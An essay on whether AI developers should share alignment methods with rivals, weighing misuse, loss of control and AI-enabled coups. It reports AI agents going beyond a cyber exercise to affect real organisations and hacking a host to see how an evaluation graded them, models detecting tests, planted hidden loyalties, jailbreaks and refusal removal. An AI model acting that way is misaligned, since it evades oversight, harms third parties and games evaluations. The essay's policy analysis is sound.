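# Sharing AI Alignment Knowledge with Rival Developers

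## The dilemma and its background

An alignment method is a technique for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers intend, or for checking that it does. The companies and governments that build advanced AI compete with one another, and whichever makes progress on alignment has to decide how much to tell the others. The decision is hard because knowledge that makes a competitor's system less dangerous can also make the competitor stronger. Writers on AI governance have discussed this decision since at least 2017.

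In the simplest case, one developer, the leader, has an alignment method that works, and a competitor, the rival, is close behind without one. The leader can publish what it knows, share it privately with the rival, share only part of it, or keep quiet. If the leader cares how things turn out for the world and not only whether it wins, it has to consider how the rival's project might end. There are four possibilities.

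| Outcome | What the rival does | Effect of sharing the method |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful system | Gives up, stalls or holds off | Less likely, or shorter-lived |
| Loss of control | Builds a powerful system and cannot control it | Less likely for any system the rival builds, but the rival may build more of them, or sooner |
| Good use | Builds a system it controls and uses it well | More likely |
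| Misuse | Builds a system it controls and does harm with it | More likely |

If the rival will build a powerful system whatever the leader does, sharing alignment knowledge makes loss of control less likely and makes it more likely that the system will obey the rival. The rival could then use the system well or misuse it. Which is more likely depends on who the rival is and what it wants, and an alignment method does not change either.

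Sharing may also affect whether and when the rival builds its system. The method might contain hints that help the rival make the system more powerful, save it months of safety work, or remove a fear of accidents that was holding it back. In each case the rival becomes more likely to build a system, and it could then lose control of that system, especially if the method is less reliable than it looks. So sharing could increase the risk of accidents, even though reducing that risk is the main reason to share. Whether to share depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

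### The terms of the dispute

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives examples of alignment methods, including a better way of detecting deceptive outputs and a training procedure that keeps a system's goals from drifting. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done, such as breaking into a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured this capability in 2026 by asking Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

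That test also produced a small example of *loss of control*, which means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice then but no longer is. The model also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a larger episode the same year, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,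 to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Both episodes fall short of the full definition because the people in charge could still investigate and change their practices, whereas the dilemma concerns cases where they could not.

*Misuse* is harm that people cause with an AI system that does what they ask. Suppose a government tells a system to search its citizens' messages for dissidents, and the system returns an accurate list. This is not an alignment failure in the sense used here, because alignment concerns the developer's intentions, which may be harmful.

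*Capability leakage* is the capability a recipient gains from knowledge shared for safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method makes models safer and also improves their performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate "capability externalities".

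Worry about leakage already limits what developers disclose. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the group had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence concerned the pace of research, not an alignment method, but METR had gathered it to judge risk.

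An *alignment tax* is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works by trial and reward, to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A developer with a large lead can accept this tax and stay in front, but one with a rival just behind it may not be able to.

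### Companies and states as rivals

The rival may be a company or a state. This difference matters fairly little for the risk of losing control of AI, because a powerful system that nobody controls threatens people in every country, whoever built it. The leader therefore has a reason to help either kind of rival avoid building one.

The stakes of misuse are higher if a state receives the leader's method than if a company does. A company will mostly want customers, and it answers to a government that can fine it or shut it down. A state has police, an army and intelligence services, with no authority above it. According to *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, dictators have so far depended on workers to produce wealth, on enforcers who have families and moral limits, and on more informers than any regime can trust. AI could remove all of these constraints. The essay nonetheless argues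 for publishing alignment methods, partly on the ground that secret government projects are the hardest for citizens to oversee.

Governments worry that joint work could threaten their security as well as their market position. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety research, such as testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, touches on national secrets. A hostile partner could also plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in infrastructure that the two sides build together. But even rival states have a reason to cooperate, because some risks cross borders and no single government can manage them. Companies that work with firms in a rival country tend to do so for commercial reasons, such as a shared supply chain or the need for compatible products.

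A leader cannot always choose which kind of rival it is dealing with. When a company publishes a method for other companies, every government can use it too. Governments also use what companies build. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* notes that in 2024 Anthropic and Meta signed deals that gave US intelligence and defence agencies access to their most advanced models.

### Bostrom's paper and the OpenAI Charter

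*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an early and influential analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, divides the long-term danger from advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions that hold such systems use them for the common good. Loss of control is a failure to solve the first problem, and misuse is one way of failing to solve the second. Sharing an alignment method with a rival helps with the control problem but leaves the political problem unchanged or makes it more pressing.

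Most of the paper is about openness in a broad sense: releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. Bostrom objected to this mainly because it would tighten the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front. The leader then loses the freedom to be careful. Bostrom imagined a control mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A team that stops to do this may lose the lead to a less careful one. He also imagined a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a developer could use only if it were well ahead. Because of these alignment taxes, leakage can hurt the leader's safety as well as its market share. The four outcomes above describe only the rival, but a leader that accidentally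 gives away capability also raises its own chance of losing control.

Bostrom treated safety techniques separately, writing that openness about them "seems unambiguously good" as long as little of it spilled over into openness of other kinds. He wanted developers to share both techniques for controlling AI and information about its risks. He also wanted outside researchers to work on safety where this wouldn't disclose too much sensitive information. One reason was that outsiders might correct a bias among developers, who can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability because they get more objective feedback on what a system can do than on whether it is safe.

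He had a mixed view of openness about capabilities, by which he meant telling the world what AI systems can do and how fast their makers expect them to improve, not giving the capabilities away. This openness would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the race.

Bostrom's judgement on safety techniques depends mainly on his proviso about spill-over. If sharing the methods also spreads a lot of capability, his objections to open source code apply to them as well. The passage is only one paragraph long, and he did not consider in it what a hostile recipient might do with a system it could control. Much of the later disagreement is about spill-over and hostile use.

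A year later OpenAI adopted a similar policy. In its 2018 Charter, it expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its work over time, and that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would matter more. This was a forecast and did not require the company to release any particular results. The Charter also contained firmer commitments to drive the broad adoption of safety research across the AI community, and to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

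In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a newer set of principles, *Our principles*. Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious alignment problems are sufficiently solved before it goes further. The new principles do not repeat the Charter's expectation about sharing safety research. The collaboration Altman describes could happen entirely in private, among a few chosen parties, unlike publication.

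### No developer has a complete method

The hypothetical leader has an alignment method that works, but as of December 2026 no real developer has one it can count on for systems much more powerful than today's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), a public version of a document written for Anthropic's staff, evhub judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Measurement is part of the problem. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or just taught it to do well on the tests. A leader may therefore be unsure whether the method it is considering sharing works.

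The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which assesses, among other dangers, the risk that the company's models act against human intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It says this could be wrong if the models are better at acting covertly, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. It rated the risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, gives the previous rating as "very low".

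METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

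The reviewers' reason matters more to the dilemma than their verdict. If a developer's models are safe because their capabilities are limited, the developer does not yet have the alignment knowledge that the hypothetical asks it to share, and it will lose this protection as its models improve. This may happen soon. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of July 2026, though still low in risk, had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

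In practice, decisions about sharing concern partial methods, such as a monitor that catches some unsanctioned actions or a training procedure that makes one kind of failure rarer. A partial method reduces but does not eliminate the rival's chance of losing control of its AI. If many developers adopt the same method, their systems may also fail in the same way. Bostrom pointed out that AI systems built from a common template might all contain the same control flaw.

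Partial alignment methods also affect the risk of misuse. A rival can do a lot of deliberate harm with a system that obeys most of the time, but staying in control of a very powerful system might require it to obey nearly always. An incomplete method could therefore be reliable enough for misuse without preventing an accident, which would make it the worst kind to share. How much this should worry a leading developer depends on what the rival already has. Leading developers' models mostly do what their users ask, and if a rival has such models, one more partial method may add little to the deliberate harm the rival could do.

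## The case for giving alignment methods to everyone

Some writers think that a leader should publish its alignment methods for anyone to use, even when the rival is a hostile state. Their argument appeals to the leader's own interests and does not need the leader to be generous:

1. An AI system that nobody controls endangers people everywhere, whoever built it.
2. The leader is therefore safer when its rivals have better alignment methods.
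3. A method that only prevents loss of control gives a rival no other advantage.
4. So publishing the method costs the leader little and lowers everyone's risk, including the leader's.

Few people dispute that the danger is shared. But the case for giving alignment methods to everyone depends heavily on the claim that a rival gets no other advantage from them, which is much more doubtful.

### A danger that rivals share

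Competitors seem to accept that they share the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out points on which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries broadly agreed, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It says that companies and countries should collaborate on some safety research even when they see themselves as competitors, because an AI malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere.

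They also argued, on commercial grounds, that a few well-publicised accidents could make people everywhere wary of the technology. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly worries that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. So a company has some reason to want safer rivals even if it doubts that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

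Casper and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison fits companies better than states. Regulators can ground either manufacturer's aircraft, and neither has much to fear from what the other might do with a reliable plane. The consensus also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Its main examples of what to share are risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification mechanisms, which are mostly ways to check a system rather than training procedures that make one aligned.

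OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on the leading developers to share safety research and what they learn about new risks, much as societies developed building codes and fire standards. In 2026 OpenAI added that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough, because the risks "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* extends the argument to governments. Its author objects that many proposals to pause AI development, including the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, cover private companies but not state programmes, although "a misaligned military AGI is no safer than a misaligned corporate one".

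### Classifying a method or publishing it

The essay imagines that the United States has developed a better alignment technique, and it compares two things the government could do.

| | Keep the method classified | Publish the method |
|---|---|---|
| US position | Temporary safety edge | Keeps its capability edge |
| Adversaries | Continue with less safe methods | Become safer too |
| Risk that someone loses control | Unchanged | Falls |
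| Public trust | Erodes | Grows |

The essay describes publication as trading "one second of lead time for moving the doomsday clock back ten minutes". The numbers are rhetorical and not based on any estimate.

The comparison slightly understates the benefit of secrecy. If the United States uses a classified method on its own systems, the risk that someone loses control still falls, though by less than if other countries used the method too. The essay also weakens its claim that losing a second of lead time matters little by quoting Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on how a small lead in AI might keep growing. If he is right, a small leak of capability could hurt the leader more than it first appears.

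The essay concedes that some alignment methods also improve capability, and treats this as a matter of degree. Its safer examples are interpretability tools (which help researchers see how a model works inside), evaluation benchmarks, monitoring systems and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its example of a mixed method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It proposes that developers publish mixed methods but redact the details that would help with capability. If that is impossible, it says they should publish anyway and accept a small downside.

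Redaction fits badly with the essay's proposal that outsiders should be able to reproduce a developer's results fully before the developer deploys its system. An outsider who has only part of a training procedure may be unable to repeat it, so for mixed methods the leader would lose some of the checking that publication is meant to allow.

The ranking also has problems, because a method can have almost no capability leakage and still be dangerous to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also describes one kind of interpretability research as relatively unproblematic to publish, but it suggests that companies should keep some research on adversarial robustness (making systems resist deliberate attack) private, in case attackers learn how to get round the defences. Red-teaming results could carry the same risk. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards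 helps people misuse that model, even though it doesn't make any model more capable.

The categories may also be too broad to rank. Interpretability, for example, covers very different techniques, and *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* argues that it makes little sense to ask how likely they are, as a group, to advance capabilities. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes leaving these judgements to an independent authority modelled on NIST, the US government's standards institute.

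### What other people can do with a published method

Publishing a method lets outsiders look for flaws that its developers have overlooked. Bostrom suggested that outsiders, besides being less biased, might have better motives. Everyone benefits from safety, but a developer's own staff have stronger private reasons to work on performance than outsiders do, so outsiders may put a larger share of their effort into safety. He thought the opposite might be true for an unusually altruistic developer, since less conscientious outsiders could dilute its focus on safety.

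A case from 2026 shows the kind of problem outsiders can find. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model often said it suspected it was being tested. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Any developer relying on similar tests would want to know about this weakness in the method. But neither Apollo's work nor METR's review of Anthropic's risk report required Anthropic to publish an alignment method. A developer can get some outside scrutiny by giving a few experts private access, but publication lets many more people examine the method, including critics the developer would not have invited.

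A free method also removes part of a rival's alignment tax. The rival avoids most of the work of inventing and testing the method but still bears the burden of using it. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower, as in Bostrom's example, a rival in a close race may ignore even a free method. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will adopt the best practices. Publication helps more when a rival wants to be careful but lacks the means.

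Sharing also avoids duplicated work, because developers that keep their methods secret must each solve the same problems. Bostrom expected less secrecy to reduce duplication in AI research generally. This has both benefits and drawbacks when the research is about capabilities, but for pure safety research it is simply a benefit. He also expected safety work to be fairly open in any case, and if so, a policy of publication would save less additional work.

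The public can check a developer more easily when the developer is open about what it does. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Outsiders could not have made this criticism if the companies had kept their frameworks secret.

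A developer can publish a method without using it, so *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* also calls for mandatory disclosure of alignment failures and for international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. State agencies would not volunteer for any of this, but the essay predicts that democratic institutions will force them to comply, as freedom-of-information laws already force agencies to release records they would rather withhold. An authoritarian rival has no comparable institutions, and it could read everything the democracies published whether or not it accepted inspections. The essay responds that nuclear powers already accept verification by their adversaries, because each prefers a world in which nobody has unsafe systems.

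Openness may even help the leader compete. Researchers like to publish, and the essay quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, predicting that US government restrictions on publishing would lead a significant number of them to work elsewhere. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits, even when adversaries are competing over technology. But his argument was about technology in general, so anyone who uses it to defend publishing alignment methods has to explain why the leader should keep its capabilities private, as the essay recommends.

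### Why developers might share willingly and still invest too little

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Published safety research is close to a public good. The developer that does the research pays for all of it, while its rivals and the public get much of the benefit.

Suppose there are five developers, and one of them could create an alignment method for $100 million. Each developer that used the method would gain $40 million from having fewer accidents with its own systems. Each would also gain $10 million for every rival that used it, because a rival's accident hurts the whole industry. Once the method exists, its inventor would gain another $40 million by giving it to the other four, so it has good reason to share. But its total gain would be $80 million, which is less than the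 method cost. No single developer would pay for the research, even though the five together would gain $400 million from it.

So the model predicts that companies will share their safety research fairly freely but do too little of it. This result assumes that rivals gain no competitive advantage from the method. If giving it away cost the inventor more than $40 million in lost business, the inventor would keep it secret.

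Other work supports the prediction of underinvestment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats the benefits of safer products to people who are not customers as positive externalities, meaning that the producer is not paid for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company supplying a language model to several competing firms that build on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because it is not paid for the full value of its safety work. The model covers risks such as toxic output and misinformation, and the beneficiaries are the supplier's customers rather than its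 rivals, but the incentive problem is much the same.

Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% of respondents wanted the field to give safety research more or much more priority. We would expect this result if companies underinvest in safety, although researchers' opinions don't measure the right amount of investment.

Developers could avoid the problem by sharing the costs. In the example, each of the five would pay $20 million for a gain of $80 million. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that AI labs collaborate on safety research, partly to avoid a race to the bottom. Trout suggests that governments could require developers to insure against catastrophes, perhaps through a single insurer that the developers own jointly. The insurer would then have a reason to fund safety research for all of them.

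A rule that only forced developers to publish would not solve the funding problem and might make it worse. Bostrom pointed out that companies may do less research if they cannot profit from keeping an idea to themselves. This matters for alignment methods only if a company benefits from being the only one to have a method, and defenders of publication say it doesn't.

### Whether alignment gives a strategic advantage

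According to *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, alignment methods "don't help you win wars or build better products". This is the weakest premise in the argument. An AI system is worth more to an owner who can rely on it. A general who doubts that a system will follow orders will keep it away from weapons, and a bank will not let an unpredictable one move money. An alignment method that removes these doubts lets both use capabilities their systems already had.

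The market for AI agents suggests that this effect is large. Casper and colleagues describe concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to adoption, which makes progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Trout gives the example of hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact, which have slowed the use of AI in core financial work. A company that eliminated them would gain a substantial advantage over competitors.

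The essay's warning about dictators supports the same point. Autonomous systems can replace a dictator's human enforcers only if they obey. An alignment method would help make them obey, so it could also make misuse easier.

The premise is more plausible for some methods than for others. Trout argues that competition gives companies good reason to prevent frequent failures that annoy customers, while work on rare catastrophes brings no clear or reliable competitive advantage. If so, the leader gives up least by publishing methods for preventing rare catastrophic failures, which companies also have the least commercial reason to develop. I don't expect this to hold for every recipient, because a government deciding whether an AI system should run its air defences would care a great deal about very rare failures.

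The essay says that publishing gives up no strategic advantage, but its conclusion requires only that the lower risk of losing control outweigh any advantage lost. A leader that believes an uncontrolled system could kill its own citizens might reasonably give up some advantage to make such a system less likely.

The essay's main reply to worries about leakage is that it would be worse for everyone to develop alignment methods in "secret silos". Each developer would test its methods on its own systems, with its own staff, under pressure to move on. The methods would probably be incomplete. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes Jakub Pachocki's view, from September 2026, that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A leader that keeps a partial method secret has to find the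 missing parts without help, and its rivals may be making mistakes it already knows how to avoid.

This is a good argument against complete secrecy, but developers can cooperate without publishing everything. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes leading competitors working together on safety. Defenders of publication can answer that such a group leaves out the developers it trusts least, such as a hostile state's military programme. Those developers could still lose control of a powerful system, and publication may be one of the few ways the group can reduce that risk.

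## The case for withholding: a controllable system can be misused

People who would keep alignment methods secret worry most that a hostile state's military programme will obtain them. They point out that a weapon is less useful if it may turn on its owner. Suppose a government wants to invade its neighbour with a fleet of autonomous drones and has an AI system powerful enough to coordinate the attack. In tests, the system sometimes abandons its orders and pursues something else, so the generals cannot plan a campaign around it. If the leading developer then publishes an alignment method that fixes this fault, the invasion becomes practical even though the drones are no faster and the system is no more capable.

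This argument holds even if the method reveals nothing that would make AI systems more capable. The method in this example meets Bostrom's condition about spill-over and still helps the invader.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the risk that a controllable system will be misused the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. Alignment helps a malicious principal by making the system more useful and less risky to use. Withholding alignment methods would leave a rival with a less useful system and more reason to fear using it.

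Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which considers future systems powerful enough to dominate humanity. Setting up a dictatorship takes many steps, and owners cannot carry out such a plan with a system they cannot rely on. A fully aligned system "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is", a phrase they quote from Friederich (2023).

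They add that a system's goals can match its owner's today but fail to change when the owner's do. A temporary match might be enough for a single attack, but a ruler who wants to govern for decades needs a system that adapts to new orders. Such a system is harder to build and more dangerous to give away.

### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

Dictators still depend on human workers and enforcers, so they have to keep them content. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) describes how automation would change a ruler's incentives. A leader who no longer needs a large police force or militia does not have to pay one, and may find it cheaper to oppress people than to provide for them.

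*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. A coup today needs soldiers who obey, officials who keep the government running and workers who keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, for example, senior US officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

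AI could remove this obstacle openly or in secret. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a military threat hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. In the secret version, the head of an AI company uses an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation passes the loyalty on to later ones, until the armed forces deploy systems loyal to the company's head.

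A few people might also carry out a successful coup by keeping the most capable AI systems for themselves. They would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. Once in power, the new rulers could replace even their closest allies with AI and might stay there indefinitely.

Both kinds of loyalty depend on alignment methods. Hidden loyalty requires especially fine control, because the system has to pass its tests and still serve its real owner. Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to attempt a coup with an obviously misaligned system, but they do not claim that alignment failures would prevent coups. If the system hides its misalignment, the plotters might go ahead and succeed, and the system could then seize power for itself. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*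 adds that plotters have to trust their AI and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check at the same time. Withholding an alignment method therefore stops a coup only if the plotters can tell that their system is unreliable, and if they can't, the coup may end in loss of control.

Governments already in power could use the same tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise argues that AI would remove the limits that human enforcers place on how repressive an autocracy can be. He describes four things a government might do with powerful AI:

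- send swarms of armed drones to defeat armies or follow individual citizens;
- read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly;
- influence people through AI agents that have got to know them over years;
- take strategic advice on diplomacy, war and research, including on how to use the other three.

Amodei also fears conquest. He doubts that other countries could defend themselves, even with nuclear weapons, if only one country's armed forces had such AI. The attacker might use AI to help find their submarines, or it might rely on surveillance and propaganda and never give them a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, because China combines advanced AI, autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

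Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes the same case. It reports that the Chinese military already uses models from DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in policies that hold them back, though this doesn't make the argument about human enforcers wrong.

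*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy describes how a country governs itself, and that outsiders should ask whether the country is aggressive. If a rival represses its own people but leaves its neighbours alone, a leader that cares only about its own security has little reason to withhold alignment knowledge, though it would have more reason if it also cared about harm to the rival's citizens.

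AI may also be less useful for repression than Amodei expects. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes how automated surveillance mistakes one neighbour for another or flags a harmless post. Such errors build up grievances and swamp the security services with false alarms. An alignment method would do little to prevent them, because they come from inaccuracy rather than disobedience. Kirk-Giannini argues in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that surveillance depends on advances in computer vision and language models that will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment. The argument for withholding is therefore weaker for surveillance than for an army without human soldiers, where a single act of disobedience could destroy the owner.

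### Obedience and the refusal of harmful orders

An obedient system can serve any owner, but developers also train their systems to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A system that refused to fire on protesters would be of little use to a dictator. However, including refusal training would not make a leader's methods safe to share, because the rival can leave it out.

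OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows that a developer can easily make a model helpful without making it harmless. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback in two rounds, first to make the model as helpful as possible and then to make it harmless. Between the rounds, a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave their names. A rival that learned the whole procedure could stop after the first round.

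Someone who obtains a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also remove its refusals. Guest and colleagues cite research in which this cost hundreds of dollars and was done on consumer-grade computers.

Refusal training is still worth sharing with a rival that wants it. Many companies do not want their customers to build weapons but are bad at preventing it. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests when testers used a well-known jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. US models complied with 8%. If a company like DeepSeek adopted better refusal training, its customers could do less harm, and its government would gain little that it could use in a war. The benefit would be smaller if the company then published the weights, as Chinese developers often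 do, because anyone could remove the refusals.

However, the owner also decides what the system refuses. A company can train a model not to explain how to make nerve gas, and a censor can use the same technique to stop it discussing a massacre. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* argues that modern alignment methods in general have this problem, and that improving them gives censors and manipulators a better tool. In constitutional AI, for example, a model learns from another model's feedback based on written principles, and a rival can write its own principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its creators' own warning that the technique makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

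*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* proposes aligning AI with a society's democratically chosen values instead of its operator's intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that, in principle, a system that served everyone's interests could not be used against anyone. In practice, they point out, people who control a model can retrain it to serve themselves. A very capable system might resist such retraining, but then its developers could not correct their own mistakes either. Even if the leading developer chooses good values for its own system, it cannot choose the values that a rival will instil with the same method.

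Methods for checking a system can also be misused. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, to protect against coups. A dictator could use the same audit to check that the army's robots were loyal to the regime and not to the engineers who built them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. They see no equally direct route from this work to catastrophic misuse, because it does not aim to change what the system pursues.

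### Whether loss of control would be worse

A leader can accept that alignment makes misuse easier and still decide to share. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe, because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. Yum compared good outcomes of aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, with bad ones, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons. Kirk-Giannini replied that many of these things would happen anyway, so only the difference made by alignment should count. The comparison also left out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent.

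Yum suggested that misaligned AI often fails in fairly harmless ways, as when translation software mangles a name. Kirk-Giannini replied that people who fear catastrophe are thinking of advanced systems that competently pursue aims nobody intended. If such systems are possible, anyone arguing for withholding has to show that the misuse it prevents would be worse than the loss of control it allows.

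Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give one reason to think misuse is the more manageable danger. Whether people misuse AI depends on what they want, what other resources they have, and who is watching and restraining them, all of which societies can influence. If a sufficiently powerful system set out to disempower humanity, people could influence little, although a gradual takeover would leave more time to respond.

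But some misuse is irreversible. Davidson and colleagues think coup leaders could use AI to preserve their rule far into the future. Amodei imagines several autocratic blocs, none able to conquer the others, each ruling a population that has no powerful AI of its own and cannot rebel. Dictatorships have ended partly because rulers died or their soldiers changed sides, but those events might not end regimes like these.

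The argument that loss of control is worse than misuse therefore depends on how likely the rival is to lose control of its system without the alignment method, and on what it would do if it kept control. If the rival mainly wants to sell software, the leader should worry more about accidents. Misuse may be the greater concern if the rival is a government that plans conquest and has a fair chance of controlling its system without help. Estimating these chances makes the choice clearer, but nobody has a reliable way to measure them.

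### Concentrating power in the leader

Withholding could leave the leader as the only party with a powerful system it can control, and the leader may not use it well. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* calls it naive to expect governments not to seize world-changing power while they can. Its author is equally worried about the alternative, in which self-improving AI systems spread to more and more owners until one of them causes a disaster.

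Suppose each owner of such a system had a 2% chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If ten owners acted independently, the risk would rise to about 18% per year. This supports withholding, but the owners would not really be independent, because each would have the other nine to fear. A sole owner would lack that restraint, and so might well be more likely to misuse the system than any one of the ten.

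Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is much higher if a single project is developing the most advanced AI. They recommend sharing access to advanced systems among several independent parties, and avoiding a centralised national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, and the list also includes AI companies such as his own. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

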